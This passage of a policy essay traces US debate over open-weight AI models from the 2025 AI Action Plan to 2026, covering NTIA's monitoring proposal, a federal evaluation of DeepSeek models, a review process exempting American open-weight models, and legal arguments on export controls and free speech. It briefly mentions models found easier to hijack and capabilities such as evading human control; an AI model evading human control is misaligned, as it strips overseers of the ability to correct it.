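In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan called for better access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. It also gave NTIA, which had earlier proposed monitoring open models, the job of bringing people together to help small businesses adopt them.

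The plan still asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national security risks and to assess Chinese systems. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and easier to hijack than the American models it tested. NTIA had wanted this kind of evidence, although the centre compared models by country more than by whether their weights were open.

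It is unclear whether any agency built the rest of NTIA's programme, which included a list of risks, thresholds and agreed responses. Much of the public tracking of the lag comes from other organisations, including Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Britain's AI safety institute. Their work is useful, but a private research group cannot make a company open a model for inspection or restrict it after a bad result.

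### The debate in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration had drawn up a voluntary process for reviewing the safety of new frontier models. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

This is nearly the reverse of Google's request for a higher standard for open models. It fits NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning, but NTIA also wanted some open models tested before release, with the results made public as far as possible. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a review that included American open-weight models would still miss the most capable ones.

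Companies that signed Nvidia's open letter in July, meanwhile, feared that premature government restrictions on open-weight models would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Meta had made much the same argument in 2024, before Chinese developers took the lead in open models.

The focus of the dispute had also changed. NTIA had mainly asked whether open weights would help people cause harm, but in 2026 much of the pressure for action came from the accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. Zhou instead described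 a combination of technical defences by American companies, bans on government purchases of Chinese models and support for American open models. Purchasing bans keep Chinese models out of federal agencies but do not stop businesses or hackers from downloading them.

Lawyers were also working on questions that NTIA had left open. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thought it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. NTIA had suggested in an endnote that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on what the model expresses.

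In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked whether the government could implement a ban. It could fine an American company for publishing weights or order an American website to take them down. It would have much more difficulty removing a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro from a server in another country or a hard drive in someone's house.
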